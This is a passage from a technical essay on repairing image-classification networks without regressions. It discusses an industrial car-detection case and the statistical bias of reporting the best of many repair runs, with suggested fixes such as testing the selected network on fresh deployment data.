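"Without regression" also has a narrow meaning here. At the weaker of two levels, overall accuracy does not fall. At the stricter level, no image in the targeted group that the network got right before the repair may become wrong, but images outside the group may. The engineers reached only the weaker level for partly hidden cars. They reached the stricter level in both front-and-rear cases, and accuracy rose slightly in the first and even less in the second.

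Their main lesson is that repair fixes very little if it must avoid all regressions. When they allowed no regressions on either the training or the test data, they typically repaired zero or one image, and some runs returned almost the original weights.

Their other lessons are practical:

- No method can guarantee the absence of regressions on unseen images, though a guarantee for known images still has value to customers.
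- The difficulty depends on the target. Partly hidden cars were hard, probably because objects can cover a car in so many ways.
- The search fixes easy and common failures first, even if a rare one matters more.
- A larger penalty for regressions reduces them, but also reduces the number of repairs.

To their surprise, checking each candidate on 1,000 correct images instead of 500 led to more regressions. They suggest this is because each broken image then carries half the penalty. But a sample twice as large should also contain about twice as many broken images, which leaves the expected total penalty unchanged, so chance is another possible explanation.

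The case is valuable because the data and the requirement came from a company rather than a benchmark. But it was a proof of concept on stored images, so it can't show how the repaired network would have performed at a customer's site.

### Choosing the best of many runs

The Fujitsu report presents the runs with the fewest regressions on the test data, which makes the repair look safer than it is. Choosing SqueezeNet's best layer on its own test photographs has the same effect, but the Fujitsu selection was made from far more runs.

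Suppose that all 660 repaired networks have a true breakage rate of 0.5% on correct inputs, and that the test set has 1,000 correct inputs. Each network would break about five on average. The chance that a given network breaks none is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the runs are independent, about four of the 660 will break none, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will. A network chosen because it broke none would still break about five of another 1,000 correct inputs on average.

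Real runs start from the same network and tend to put the same borderline images at risk of misclassification, so their scores differ less by chance than those of independent runs would. Some settings are also better than others, so the run with the best score is probably better than average, though not as good as its score.

A wider error margin can partly correct for the selection. The 95% bound of about 3/n, which applies when none of n correct inputs breaks, holds for one network tested once. For the best of 660 networks, the chances of a misleading perfect score add up, so the bound rises to ln(660/0.05)/n, or about 9.5/n. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.95% instead of 0.3%. Even this bound assumes that nobody used the test results to decide which settings to try next, which is hard to be sure of when the search is done by hand.

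A simpler solution is to test only the selected network on fresh data, as You and colleagues did. A network that breaks 0.5% of inputs then has only a 0.7% chance of breaking none of 1,000 new ones, however many candidates it was selected from.

The fresh images should come from the place where the system will run, since a held-out part of an old collection comes from the same cameras and weather as the rest. To reduce labeling, a company could run both networks on incoming images and have people check only the disagreements, because a repair can break or fix an image only if N and N′ give it different labels. If the networks disagreed on 2% of 10,000 images, people would need to label only those 200 to count the images the repair had broken and the ones it had fixed.
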